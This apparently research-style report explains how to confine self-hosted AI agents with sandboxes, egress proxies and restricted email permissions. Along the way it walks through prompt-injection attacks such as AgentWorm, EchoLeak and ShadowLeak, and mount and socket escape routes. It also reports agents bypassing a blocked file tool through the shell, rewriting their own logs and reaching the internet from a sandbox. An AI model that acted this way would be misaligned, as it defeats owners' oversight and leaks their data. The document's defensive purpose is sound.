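A watchdog detects when a program has hung or is stuck in a loop. Li and colleagues class it as missing. They class retries as degraded, because the model controls when to try again and nothing enforces a growing pause between attempts. A failing action may then repeat quickly, along with side effects such as sending a duplicate email. Both classifications rest on analysis. Li and colleagues also found no single register of an agent's background jobs, so an owner who wants to stop everything has no complete list.

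The evidence on logs is better. In the experiments, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own logs when the user had turned off permission checks. This makes anomaly detection less trustworthy when it depends on those logs.

Restart policies and anomaly detection are not among the 116 mechanisms, and the configuration survey did not cover them. Other software on the machine usually handles both, so an agent's manual or configuration file would often contain nothing about them. Hermes blocks its agent from restarting its own gateway, because doing so could cause a loop of restarts. This shows that one developer took the problem seriously, but not how many owners have a sound restart policy.

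### The evidence for each safeguard

The ratings in the last column apply to the findings as worded in the table. A strong result for three coding agents is little evidence of how often owners of other agents lack the same safeguard.

| Safeguard | What was found | Kind of evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off by default in OpenClaw, on by default in Codex CLI | Documentation and tests | Strong |
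| Sandbox in actual use | None in 50 published OpenClaw backups and deployments | Survey by Zhang and colleagues | Weak to moderate: biased sample, possibly the wrong setting |
| Restrictions on shell commands | No prompts by default in OpenClaw; no restrictions in the same 50 files | Documentation and survey | Strong for the default, moderate for actual use |
| Gateway authentication | Present in 29 of 36 backups and 2 of 14 active deployments | Survey | Moderate for backups, weak for active deployments |
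| Egress filtering | No rule covering shell commands in three coding agents | Tests by Li and colleagues, in bypass mode or by script | Moderate |
| Email limits | No cap on recipients in one experiment | Case study by Shapira and colleagues | Weak as a guide to other set-ups |
| Memory limit | None exposed by three coding agents | Tests | Strong |
| Disk, process and token limits | No counterpart found in agent software | Analysis of documentation | Moderate |
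| Watchdog and enforced pauses between retries | Watchdog missing; retries left to the model | Analysis of documentation | Weak to moderate |
| Log that the agent cannot change | Two of three coding agents could rewrite their own | Tests | Strong |
| Restart policy | Not covered by either study | None on how common it is | Unknown |
| Anomaly detection | Not covered by either study | None on how common it is | Unknown |

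## How does a sandbox confine shell commands, and what does it leave exposed?

To open a file or contact a server, an ordinary program must make a system call, a request that the kernel either carries out or answers with an error. A single shell command may make hundreds of these calls. A sandbox changes which calls succeed, and which files and connections they can reach, for one process and everything that process starts. It does this regardless of how the model came to request the command.

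The usual alternative to a sandbox is to ask the owner to approve each command. InfoQ (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those commands may have deserved approval, but someone who approves nearly every request is unlikely to read each one closely. When Anthropic added a sandbox, the number of prompts fell by 84%.

### A check on one tool is not enough

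A sandbox has to apply to the process because an agent usually has several ways to do the same thing. For example, in one experiment, Gemini CLI's agent wrote a forbidden file through the shell.

Li and colleagues also ran the experiment with a script in place of the model. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in the mode that bypasses permission checks. It also blocked writes that used ".." in the path to leave the folder, or that went through a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. In the bypass mode, the file tools of Claude Code and Codex CLI allowed the write. When the script tried the same write as a shell command, it succeeded under all three programs.

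All five runs with a real model ended the same way, but that is too few to rule out a true rate as low as 57%. There was no attacker. The model probably looked for another way to finish its task after the file tool returned an error.

For the file tool, the harness checks each path against the project folder. A shell command runs as a separate process that opens files itself, bypassing that check. The harness could inspect the command's text, but a command can start a script that starts another program. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the harness can't see or control what happens after that. A kernel rule attaches to a process and passes to all its children, so it blocks the write whichever program attempts it.

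Having an agent start a sub-agent to handle part of a task doesn't add a boundary either. In all 45 runs where Li and colleagues tested this, the sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could.

### From a separate account to a separate kernel

The weakest form of confinement is to run the agent's commands from a second user account. The kernel applies its ordinary file permissions, so the commands can't open the owner's private files or read the secret keys in the environment variables of the owner's other programs. They still share the kernel and network with those programs, and they can read any file that all users may read, which on some systems includes much of the owner's home directory. Commands run at full speed and nearly all software works, but the owner has to set up shared folders for the agent's files. A kernel flaw that gives an ordinary user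 administrator rights would expose the whole machine.

Kernel rules are tighter than account permissions because they can deny a process things its account is allowed to do. On Linux, Landlock limits which files a process can open, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that starts a command with a restricted view of the file system. On macOS, Seatbelt restricts both files and network access.

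LocalGPT's *Shell Sandbox* describes how one self-hosted agent applies these rules to each command. LocalGPT starts a copy of itself, which uses Landlock to give up access to most files, then uses seccomp to block network calls, and finally replaces itself with the shell. Landlock comes first because seccomp would otherwise block calls needed to set it up. By default, the command can read and write the project folder and a temporary folder, and can read the system's programs. It can't open folders such as ~/.ssh, which holds login keys for other machines.

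These commands still run on the host's kernel. Seccomp limits which kernel functions an attacker can reach, but a flaw in one that remains reachable could still expose the whole machine. The rules barely affect speed, but compatibility is a bigger problem. Landlock needs Linux 5.13 or later, and Apple has deprecated Seatbelt, although it still works. If the machine supports none of these, LocalGPT asks the owner to acknowledge that the sandbox is missing, then runs commands with only a time limit and resource caps. According to LocalGPT, Codex CLI stops when Landlock is missing, which is safer for an unattended agent.

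A sandbox's protection also depends on its settings. According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2025, Claude Code's sandbox let commands read almost the entire computer by default but restricted where they could write. A command could therefore read a private key, and only the network rules would stop it from sending the key elsewhere.

A container uses a Linux feature called namespaces to hide most of the machine. It shares the host's kernel, so hostile code can attack the kernel directly and, if it succeeds, control the host. For this reason, NVIDIA puts Docker in the same class as Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Containers start quickly and run commands at close to normal speed. The main inconvenience is that a container has only the software in its image, the template from which it starts. OpenClaw's default image includes Python but not Node, which some add-ons need.

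gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the command and the host. It intercepts each system call and answers it itself, and it asks the real kernel for only a limited set of operations. To escape, an attacker would normally need a flaw in gVisor and then another in the host. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, a demonstration on gVisor's own site, ran OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and a smaller agent called PicoClaw this way. They let OpenClaw run as root, the administrator account, because root inside gVisor has no such rights on the host.

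gVisor slows down work that makes many system calls, such as unpacking thousands of small files. Some networking also breaks. Perot and Chen had to replace container names with fixed addresses in one part of their set-up. iximiuz Labs' *OpenClaw on K3s with agent-sandbox + gVisor Playground* notes that a standard command for connecting to a program in a container fails, because gVisor has its own network code.

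The strongest option is a small virtual machine, or microVM, with its own complete kernel. It shares the host's hardware and virtualisation software, plus any folders and connections the owner passes in. An attacker who exploits the microVM's kernel controls only the microVM, and needs another flaw, in the virtualisation software, to reach the host. A microVM needs its own share of memory and usually takes longer to start than a container. NVIDIA considers the slowdown modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. Many rented servers are themselves virtual machines and don't allow another one to run inside them.

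Anthropic uses different methods for different products, according to *How we contain Claude across products* (Willison, 2026). Its website claude.ai runs code in gVisor on Anthropic's servers, Claude Code uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap on the developer's machine, and the desktop assistant Cowork uses a full virtual machine.

For someone running a single agent, good settings probably matter more than the choice between a container and a microVM. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw's container is only as strong as its configuration. A microVM's separate kernel does not protect a private folder if the owner gives the sandbox access to it.

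### One command in OpenClaw's default container

OpenClaw's sandbox is strict once an owner turns it on. OpenClaw's *Docker backend* lists the defaults as no network access, a read-only root filesystem, and no Linux capabilities. Commands also run as a non-root user.

Suppose a hidden instruction in the supplier's email leads the model to output a command that would copy last month's bank statement to a stranger's server. The gateway passes the command to Docker, which runs it in the agent's container. The gateway does this for every session only if the owner has set the sandbox mode to "all". In "non-main" mode, commands from the owner's main conversation with the agent still run on the host.

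Inside the container, the shell starts as a user called "sandbox". Linux divides the administrator's powers into units called capabilities, such as the power to change the owner of any file, and OpenClaw removes all of them. Another setting prevents a program from gaining more rights than the program that started it, which disables tools such as sudo that normally run a command as administrator.

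The command then does not find the bank statement, because the container has only the image's system files and a separate workspace. According to OpenClaw's *Workspace access*, even the agent's own workspace, with its notes and instructions, stays outside the container by default.

The command also can't hide a malicious program among the system files, because the root filesystem is read-only. It can write only to its workspace and a few temporary folders. The upload fails too, because the container has no network connection.

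The error messages go back to the model as text. The gateway is outside the container and has its own network connection, so the model can still answer the supplier. Cutting off the container's network stops commands from sending data out directly, but if the statement had been in the container, the model could still have printed it with one command and pasted the text into its reply.

The same settings also prevent useful work. The agent can't answer a legitimate question about invoice 212 because it can't see the statements, and it can't easily install missing software. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* explains that installing Node through a set-up command requires network access, a writable root filesystem and the root user, which means giving up three of the four protections. Building a custom image in advance avoids this.

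### How one mount undoes the protection

To let the agent search for invoices, the owner has to mount a folder from the host, which makes it appear inside the container. For an owner named Anna, a careful mount would be "/home/anna/statements:/statements:ro". The first part is the folder on the host, the second is its location in the container, and "ro" makes it read-only.

A careless mount would be "/home/anna:/home/anna:rw", which shares Anna's entire home directory and allows writing. All four protections are still on, but they no longer help much. The read-only root doesn't cover mounted folders. Running as a non-root user may not help either, because Linux checks file access by account number, not name. The first ordinary account is usually number 1000 both on the host and in the container, so the user "sandbox" often has the same access to Anna's files as she does. The process then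 needs no capabilities to read them, because it appears to own them.

A hijacked command in the container can also get around the missing network through Anna's home directory. The directory contains start-up files such as .zshrc, whose commands run whenever she opens a terminal. Any line the hijacked command adds to that file will then run on the host, with her permissions and her network connection.

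OpenClaw makes this mistake harder to make. OpenClaw's *Multiple folders for one agent* explains that mounting a folder outside the workspace requires an override whose name begins with "dangerously". Even then, OpenClaw blocks system folders, the socket that controls Docker, and common credential folders such as ~/.ssh and ~/.aws. It also follows symbolic links before it checks a path. The documentation says that OpenClaw refuses parent folders that would expose blocked system paths, but it doesn't specify whether this includes a home directory that contains ~/.ssh. No standard list can include the folder where Anna keeps her bank statements. An owner who starts a container by hand with Docker gets none of these checks.

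### Commands only, or the whole agent?

OpenClaw's sandbox confines the agent's shell commands and file operations. According to OpenClaw's *What gets sandboxed*, the gateway stays outside the sandbox, as do any tools the owner has explicitly allowed to run there. The mail password and the model provider's key therefore never need to enter the sandbox, where a hijacked command could steal them.

The rest of the agent still runs with the owner's full rights, so a flaw in the gateway can expose the whole account. NVIDIA warns that add-on scripts and the programs that start tool servers often run outside this kind of sandbox. LocalGPT's kernel rules cover even less because they apply only to shell commands. Its file tools rely on path checks in LocalGPT's own code.

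Putting the whole agent inside the sandbox protects the host from those flaws. NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH keys* describes NemoClaw, a package that runs all of OpenClaw in a container with Landlock rules. The agent can write only to a few named locations, and it can't change the rules once the sandbox exists. But unless the owner takes further steps, the credentials are in the same sandbox as the shell.

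A proxy, a program that relays network requests, can keep keys out of the sandbox by adding them from outside. Docker offers this for OpenClaw. The agent sends a request to its model provider without the real key, and the proxy inserts the key after the request has left the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how Claude Code on the web similarly keeps the credentials for a developer's code repository out of the sandbox. OpenClaw can also run coding sessions on temporary cloud machines. According to OpenClaw, these machines hold no permanent credentials, and their temporary credentials expire after ten minutes.

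A proxy stops an attacker from stealing the key but not from misusing it. While a hijacked command is running, the proxy may add the key to the command's requests, so the attacker could still spend the owner's money. If a proxy added the mail password in the same way, the command could send email without having access to the password.

The two arrangements can also be combined. Perot and Chen ran Hermes Agent in one gVisor sandbox and its commands in another. This is the better design for an agent that reads email from strangers, because the outer sandbox protects the owner's computer from the agent, and the inner one protects the credentials from the commands.

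Running the gateway itself in a Docker container can weaken this design, because the gateway then needs access to the host's Docker socket to start sandboxes for its commands. Anyone who controls that socket can start a container with the host's entire disk mounted, so the gateway's own container offers little protection. Perot and Chen avoided this by running a separate copy of Docker inside gVisor. A virtual machine that contains both the gateway and Docker also works.

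### The AgentWorm test

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of OpenClaw's sandbox against an attack. Their attack, AgentWorm, is a prompt injection that gets an agent to save the injected prompt in its instruction file and pass it on to other agents.

The researchers ran an unmodified copy of OpenClaw 2026.3.12 on an isolated network. They tested each combination of three attack delivery methods and three harmful actions five times on each of four models, for a total of 180 trials per defence. An attack succeeded only if the injected text stayed in the instruction file, took effect after a restart, and spread to others.

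In a larger set of runs, the attack succeeded in 65% of trials without defences. The most specific warnings in the agent's instructions, which told it never to change its own files at a stranger's request, reduced the success rate to 37%.

Restricting the shell to a few harmless commands, or turning it off, stopped all the harmful actions, so the attack's success rate was zero by the researchers' definition. But the agent still saved the injected text with its file tool. The text reached the instruction file in 75% of trials and spread in 70%, only slightly less often than without the restriction. Gemini CLI had the opposite gap, since it guarded the file tool but left the shell open.

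With the sandbox on, nothing reached the instruction file, ran after a restart, or spread. Zhang and colleagues point out that this follows from the design, because the file tool wrote to a temporary container instead of the real instruction file. Five trials per combination are enough to confirm such a mechanism, but too few to estimate a small failure rate.

The result therefore depends on preventing the agent from changing the real instruction file. OpenClaw's default workspace setting gives the agent no access to the file, and its read-only setting lets the agent see the file but not change it. If an owner chooses the read-write setting so that the agent can update its own notes, the real file is inside the container, and an injected instruction could make the agent change it despite the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends blocking an agent from writing to its own configuration files wherever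 they are, which would prevent this.

The test also counted only lasting infections, not cases where an agent obeyed an injected instruction once, for example by emailing a document. Zhang and colleagues did not try to break out of the container, and their attack messages followed fixed templates. The zero result is strong evidence that the sandbox stops this way of spreading, but it does not measure how often the sandbox stops prompt injection in general.

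### Misuse of what the sandbox allows

The main objection to sandboxes is that they don't stop an agent from misusing what it is allowed to use. In a demonstration, Perot and Chen ran OpenClaw entirely inside gVisor and had it take a screenshot of a website. The chat page couldn't display the image, so the agent uploaded it to a temporary image-hosting service and replied with the link. The sandbox worked as intended and the screenshot was harmless, but an agent could upload a picture of a bank statement in the same way.

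Li and colleagues make the objection more generally. They rate a host sandbox as meeting all three of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, but find that it supplies none of the protections missing inside the agent. For example, it can't undo a half-finished task or trace a harmful action to the document that led to it.

A sandbox limits the damage when other safeguards fail. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic argues that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the harm a failure could do keeps growing because agents get more access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and it now grants that access routinely. Limiting the damage becomes more valuable as agents get more access, even if they fail less often.

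A sandbox limits the damage a hijacked command can do to the owner's computer. Without one, the command could delete everything in the owner's account. In OpenClaw's default container, it can ruin the sandbox's workspace, but the owner can delete the container and create a new one. NVIDIA recommends replacing sandboxes regularly, for instance once a week for a virtual machine, because old files and forgotten keys accumulate.

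A sandbox is much less effective at protecting a mailbox than at confining shell commands. An email agent needs to read private messages and send replies, so the owner has to allow both. If an injected instruction makes the agent forward a confidential message through its normal mail connection, a microVM offers no more protection than no sandbox.

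## How can outgoing network traffic be filtered without stopping useful work?

A home router or office firewall usually blocks connections opened from outside but allows nearly all connections opened from inside, along with their replies, so that people can load web pages. An agent opens outgoing connections to its model provider, its mail server and the sites it downloads from. A hijacked command that sends a bank statement to a stranger's server also uses an outgoing connection, so the firewall usually lets it through. The command can also connect to an attacker's machine and receive further instructions, which gives the attacker a remote shell without any incoming connection. NVIDIA's AI Red Team lists filtering outgoing traffic (egress filtering) as one of three mandatory controls for agents that run commands.

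Without a filter, the model's refusal may be all that stops an agent from sending out private data. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 attack tests on OpenClaw and five products based on it. Data exfiltration attempts never succeeded on KimiClaw, MaxClaw, or OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 mini. They succeeded in 13% of tests on ArkClaw and AutoClaw and 80% on QClaw. When OpenClaw ran Kimi K2.5 instead, the success rate was 20%.

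These percentages are consistent with a category of only 15 tests, in which 20% would be three successes. The products also ran on different models, so the figures are a poor way to rank the products. Wang and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's zero to the model's tendency to refuse, so an owner who switches models could lose that protection without noticing.

### One way out of the sandbox

The standard control starts by blocking all outgoing traffic from the sandbox. A list of forbidden destinations would not prevent data theft, because an attacker can rent a server that isn't on it. OpenClaw's default container already has no network access. To make the agent useful, the operator runs a proxy outside the sandbox and lets the sandbox connect only to that proxy.

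The easy way to send traffic to a proxy is to set the HTTPS_PROXY environment variable to its address. Apache Magpie, an open-source framework, points its tools at a local filtering proxy this way. Many programs follow the variable, but they can ignore it.

OpenClaw's built-in proxy support has a similar gap. According to OpenClaw's *Network proxy*, OpenClaw routes its own web traffic through a proxy that the owner must supply. Other programs that the agent starts may bypass the proxy, and OpenClaw's connection to the chat system IRC always does. The developers describe the feature as "not an OS-level network sandbox".

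The stronger method uses the kernel to force traffic through the proxy. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, gives each sandbox its own network namespace, a separate set of network connections and routes. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that this namespace has one virtual cable, which leads to the proxy. A program that ignores HTTPS_PROXY therefore has no other network route out of the sandbox.

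A shell command can bypass a check that is built into an agent's fetch tool. Li and colleagues had three coding agents fetch a page from an internal host, a machine that outsiders can't reach. Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the host in their fetch tools, while Codex CLI has no fetch tool of its own. A scripted shell command reached the host under all three programs.

When a real model chose the actions, Codex CLI's agent reached the internal host in all five runs, and Gemini CLI's agent reached it in one. Claude Code's agent never reached it because the model never tried, not because a barrier stopped it. All three programs used the same model, so Li and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the instructions and tools each program gives it, but they did not separate the effects of the two. Five runs are too few to rank the programs.

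### From a name to an address

When a command requests a connection through the proxy to registry.npmjs.org on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, the proxy first compares the name and port with the allowlist. OpenShell also checks which program opened the connection. It gets the program's location from the kernel and refuses the connection if the program's file has changed since its first use. An entry for git therefore doesn't cover an unknown script, though a hijacked command can still run git.

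If the entry matches, the proxy looks up the numeric address. Programs normally do this themselves by querying DNS, the internet's directory of names. But a DNS query can carry data out, because whoever runs a domain can receive queries for any name under it. The sandbox should therefore have no DNS access of its own. If the proxy checks the allowlist before it looks up a name, a query about an unlisted name never leaves the machine.

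The proxy must check the IP address as well as the domain name. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the owner of a name changes its address between the check and the connection, so that an approved name points to a machine inside the victim's network. To prevent this, the proxy looks up the name, checks the resulting address, and connects to that same address.

Three groups of addresses matter most here:

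- 127.0.0.0/8 is the machine itself, where OpenClaw's gateway listens.
- 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12 and 192.168.0.0/16 are home and office networks, with their file servers, printers and router settings.
- 169.254.0.0/16 includes 169.254.169.254, the metadata service on many rented servers. Programs on the server can often get cloud credentials from it just by asking.

OpenClaw's full list also includes the equivalents in IPv6, the newer address format, and IPv6 addresses that contain an older IPv4 address. A filter that only recognises the usual notation would miss these. OpenShell always blocks the machine's own addresses and the metadata range. It allows an address on the home or office network if the owner has listed the machine by its exact name, so an agent can still use a file server.

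OpenClaw advises against allowlists based on domain names unless the operator fully trusts the DNS path, whereas OpenShell's allowlists mostly use names. I think names are the practical choice, because large services change their IP addresses often and a list of addresses would keep going out of date. OpenClaw's advice is a good reason to give the proxy a trusted DNS server and to keep the address check.

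Finally, the proxy logs each refusal. OpenClaw recommends recording the destination, the decision, the status and the reason, but never the body of the request, its cookies or its login headers. Recording those would leave secrets in the log.

NVIDIA recommends starting with a minimal list of allowed hosts and using the log of refused requests to find what is missing. An owner could run the agent's normal tasks for a few days, then add the hosts those tasks needed. OpenShell can also show a refused request to the operator, who may approve it immediately.

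NVIDIA's advice conflicts on how long such an approval should last. In OpenShell, an approved host stays on the list until the operator destroys the sandbox. NVIDIA's AI Red Team argues that approvals should never carry over, because a legitimate approval can be abused later. Neither arrangement helps an agent that works unattended at night, so it is better to write a narrow permanent rule during the day and let all other connections fail.

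### Reading encrypted requests

Most of this traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. A simple proxy checks the host and port, then relays encrypted data it can't read. It therefore can't detect whether an agent is downloading code from GitHub or uploading a bank statement there.

To see the difference, the proxy has to decrypt each request, check it, and send it to the real server over a second encrypted connection. Programs in the sandbox accept this only if they trust the proxy's certificates, so the operator has to install the proxy's certificate authority there. OpenShell does this automatically and creates a new authority for each sandbox.

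The proxy can then check the path and method of each request. The method is the verb at the start, such as GET, which normally retrieves data, or POST, PUT and DELETE, which usually send, replace and remove it, respectively. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* recommends GET-only rules for any service that the agent only reads, and warns that allowing DELETE on GitHub's API lets an agent delete repositories.

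Two OpenShell defaults can leave traffic less restricted than an owner expects. If an entry has no "protocol" field, the proxy checks only the host, port and program. If it has one, the proxy also checks the method and path rules, but the default enforcement setting, "audit", only logs requests that break them. This is useful for a trial period, but the proxy doesn't block those requests until the owner changes the setting to "enforce". A complete entry looks like "api.example.com:443:read-only:rest:enforce".

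NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI agent to only git* gives a sample policy that lets git reach github.com on port 443 but has no protocol field. Under the defaults above, the agent could upload as freely as it downloads.

### Keys that the agent never holds

The proxy can also keep keys out of the sandbox, as Docker's does for OpenClaw. In NVIDIA's OpenShell, the agent holds only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key. Each key is tied to a particular endpoint, so any other server receives only the placeholder.

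In OpenShell, the agent sends its model requests to a made-up local address, "inference.local", and OpenShell adds the model provider's key outside the sandbox. NVIDIA warns owners not to put the provider's real host on the allowlist as well, because a command could then reach it directly with a different key. If that key belonged to an attacker, the owner's data would go to the attacker's account.

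This doesn't work with every program. Sandbox0's *Network Policy* lists three exceptions: programs that accept only one specific certificate, programs that don't trust the proxy's authority, and older programs that have to read a fixed key from a file or an environment variable. For these, the owner has to put a real key in the sandbox. NVIDIA's AI Red Team recommends short-lived tokens, so that a stolen one soon stops working.

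The key's permissions still matter, because a hijacked command can use a key it can't see. If the agent only reads code, its GitHub token should be read-only too. GitHub will then reject an upload made with that token, even if the proxy's rule mistakenly allows it.

### An allowlist for four services

Suppose an OpenClaw agent needs a model provider, GitHub, the npm registry (the main source of JavaScript packages) and its owner's Gmail account. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes NemoClaw's basic allowlist for OpenClaw, which has a GET-only entry for the npm registry and leaves out GitHub and messaging services until the owner adds them. The list below follows the same pattern, with all entries on port 443.

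| Destination | Program | Allowed requests | What the entry still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| inference.local, which leads to the model provider | openclaw | POST to the model, GET for the list of models | Sending the provider anything the agent can read, and spending the owner's money |
| github.com | git | GET, and POST only to paths ending in "git-upload-pack" | Copying any public repository, including a hostile one, and any private one the token covers |
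| api.github.com | gh, GitHub's command-line tool | GET | Reading issues and comments, which may contain injected instructions |
| registry.npmjs.org | npm | GET | Downloading any public package, including a malicious one, which may then run in the sandbox |
| gmail.googleapis.com | the mail tool | GET to read, POST to send | Reading the whole mailbox and sending anything to anyone |

The entry for github.com needs to allow POST requests to "git-upload-pack", which git uses to request files. Git names its paths from the server's side, so GitHub sends code to the agent through "git-upload-pack" and accepts code from the agent through "git-receive-pack". Allowing only "git-upload-pack" lets the agent copy a repository but not upload to one. If the agent's job includes uploading code, the owner can also allow "git-receive-pack" for a single repository, since the URL path contains the repository's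 name.

Allowing only GET requests to the npm registry also has a small drawback. When npm installs packages, it sends the registry a list of them by POST to check for known vulnerabilities. The rule blocks this check, so the owner would have to run it elsewhere or allow POST requests to its path.

Owners who use NemoClaw should check which npm rule is in force. NVIDIA says the npm entry in the basic list allows only GET requests, while the npm preset lets registry traffic through without inspection for compatibility. NemoClaw's default "balanced" tier includes this preset.

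This list stops a hijacked command from copying a bank statement to a stranger's server or uploading it to GitHub. The command may still be able to email the statement, so the mail account needs its own limits.

Separate allowlists would reduce that risk. The gateway needs to reach the model and the mail service, but shell commands need to reach only GitHub and npm. If the gateway and the commands run in separate sandboxes, each can have its own allowlist, and a hijacked command has no direct route to Gmail.

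### What a filter cannot stop

NVIDIA warns that "each allowed endpoint is a potential data exfiltration path". The risk is greatest at services where anyone can open an account and store files, because an attacker can open one too. Restricting HTTP methods and paths reduces the risk, but a GET request can still carry data in its URL. Such a request could leak a password to a website the attacker runs, but it poses little risk at the npm registry, where an attacker can't normally read the server's logs.

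An entry for a shared domain can allow more than it appears to. The Gmail entry covers a single service, but "*.googleapis.com" would also allow storage.googleapis.com, where any Google Cloud customer can store files. Lists of IP addresses have the same weakness, because large hosting networks often serve many unrelated sites from one address.

A proxy that decrypts traffic can search requests for account numbers, but it can miss data that a command encrypted or disguised before sending. These searches help catch mistakes, such as an agent attaching the wrong file, but are much less useful against an attacker who expects them. Li and colleagues call for limits on each task's connections and bandwidth, which would at least slow a large theft.

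Some data leaves from another machine. Li and colleagues mention image links as one route. An agent's reply can include an image link with private text in its address. If the chat app loads the image automatically, the request comes from the owner's phone and bypasses the proxy.

An allowlist is hardest to use for an agent whose job is open web browsing, since nobody can list in advance the sites it will need. One compromise is to allow a search service but not the sites it finds. NemoClaw's default tier does this if the owner chooses a search provider. The agent can then answer many questions from the search results, but it can't read most pages in full.

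If the agent has to read any page it finds, the filter can still protect the owner's internal network and the metadata service, but it can no longer prevent data theft. A better protection is to run a separate browsing agent that has no private files, keys or mailbox to steal from, and have it pass written notes to the main agent. The notes could still contain an injected instruction, so the main agent should keep its narrow allowlist.

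### The proxy as a target

A proxy that handles all outgoing traffic becomes the most valuable program to attack, because it processes requests that hostile text may have shaped, can read the decrypted traffic, and may hold every key. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) recounts that AI agents at OpenAI reached the open internet through software on their one permitted network route.

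According to Green, one of the company's internal teams saw a warning sign in late May but did nothing, and the security team acted only when the software crashed in early July. The security team then rebuilt the machine without fixing a different flaw that had been public for weeks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that the shared component involved had broader access than it needed.

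A self-hosted agent's proxy is usually much simpler, but it still needs security updates as promptly as anything exposed to the internet. It should run outside the sandbox under its own user account, with no access to the owner's files and only the keys that the allowlist requires. A firewall rule on the host can also block the proxy from connecting to the internal network, in case the proxy's own check fails.

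A proxy crash, a sudden rise in traffic or a run of refused requests to unfamiliar hosts should trigger an alert to the owner through a channel the agent doesn't control. If the proxy stops, the sandbox should lose its connection, because falling back to a direct connection would let the agent keep working without a filter.

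## What limits should an agent's email account have?

The Gmail entry in that allowlist lets the agent read the whole mailbox and send anything to anyone. A network filter or sandbox can do little to limit this, because harmful and useful emails go to the same Google server in the same kind of request.

The mailbox credential is a further problem because it usually works from any computer. If a hijacked agent emails it to an attacker, the attacker can log in from their own server, where the owner's sandbox and proxy have no effect. NVIDIA warns that exposed secrets remain a risk even behind network controls.

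The limits therefore have to be enforced by the mail provider or by a mail broker, a small service between the agent and the mailbox. The broker holds the credential and accepts a few kinds of request, such as "read this message" or "send this reply", which it checks against the owner's rules. Like the network proxy, it should run outside the agent's sandbox under its own user account. The owner also has to remove Gmail from the agent's network allowlist, or a command could bypass the broker.

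### EchoLeak

Limits on sending are not enough by themselves, as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed in 2025. Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. Aim Security found the flaw, called EchoLeak, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public material.

The attacker sent an employee an email that got past Microsoft's prompt injection filter because it looked like an ordinary business request. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. Instructions in the email made Copilot add an image to its answer, with the confidential details in the image's web address. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a notation that puts the address on a separate line.

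The chat window then tried to load the image. It accepted images only from approved domains, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. That service therefore sent the data to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click anything, and the email told Copilot not to mention it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

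Copilot could not send email on its own, so a ban on sending would have changed nothing. An owner who makes an agent's mailbox read-only should also turn off automatic image loading and link previews in the chat app where the agent replies.

Reddy and Gujral's most direct remedy is to exclude email from unknown outsiders when an agent answers questions about internal matters. That would have stopped EchoLeak at the first step, though they tested none of their remedies. It also makes it hard for an agent to answer suppliers, since a question about invoice 212 requires both the supplier's email and the owner's bank statements.

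A later attack, ShadowLeak, used a hidden instruction in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool put data from a connected Gmail account into a web address and visit that address. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's network might have no record of it. The same could happen with a self-hosted agent if its web-browsing tool runs on the model provider's servers, because those requests don't pass through the owner's proxy.

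### A mailbox of its own

The simplest way to limit what an agent can leak is to give it a separate account and forward only the mail it needs. A hijacked agent then can't read years of the user's old mail, or the password-reset links that other websites send to the user's main address, which an attacker could use to take over accounts on those sites. If something goes wrong, the user can suspend the agent's account without losing their own.

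Gmail filters can do the forwarding, for instance for everything from Anna's suppliers. Google says that Workspace, its paid version for organisations, allows 40 forwarding filters per account. The agent will miss a message from a new supplier until Anna adds a filter, and it can't search her older correspondence. An agent that tidies her main inbox can't work this way, so its permissions matter more.

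### What Gmail's permissions fail to separate

A program that connects to Gmail asks for one or more scopes, which are named permissions that the user grants. The main ones, as Google defines them, are these:

| Scope | Reading | Drafting and sending | Deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Headers and labels only | No | No |
| gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No |
| gmail.send | No | Sending only | No |
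| gmail.compose | Drafts | Both | Drafts |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Both | To the trash only |
| mail.google.com | Yes | Both | Permanently |

None of these scopes lets an agent draft mail without also letting it send. An owner who wants the agent to prepare replies for a person to send has to grant gmail.compose, which permits both. Sorting mail has the same problem. Nylas, a company that connects apps to mailboxes, lists gmail.modify as the narrowest scope for changing or deleting a message, and that scope includes sending. The scopes also don't distinguish between recipients or between old and recent messages.

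Older mail programs use the IMAP, POP3 and SMTP protocols instead of Google's own interface. Google's *Restricted Scopes* puts any use of these protocols under the mail.google.com permission, so an agent that connects this way can permanently delete mail even if it only needs to read it.

Microsoft divides email permissions differently. According to Graph Permissions, *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* lets an app create, change and delete mail but not send it. An agent with this permission on a Microsoft work or school account can therefore draft mail without being able to send it, but it can also delete mail.

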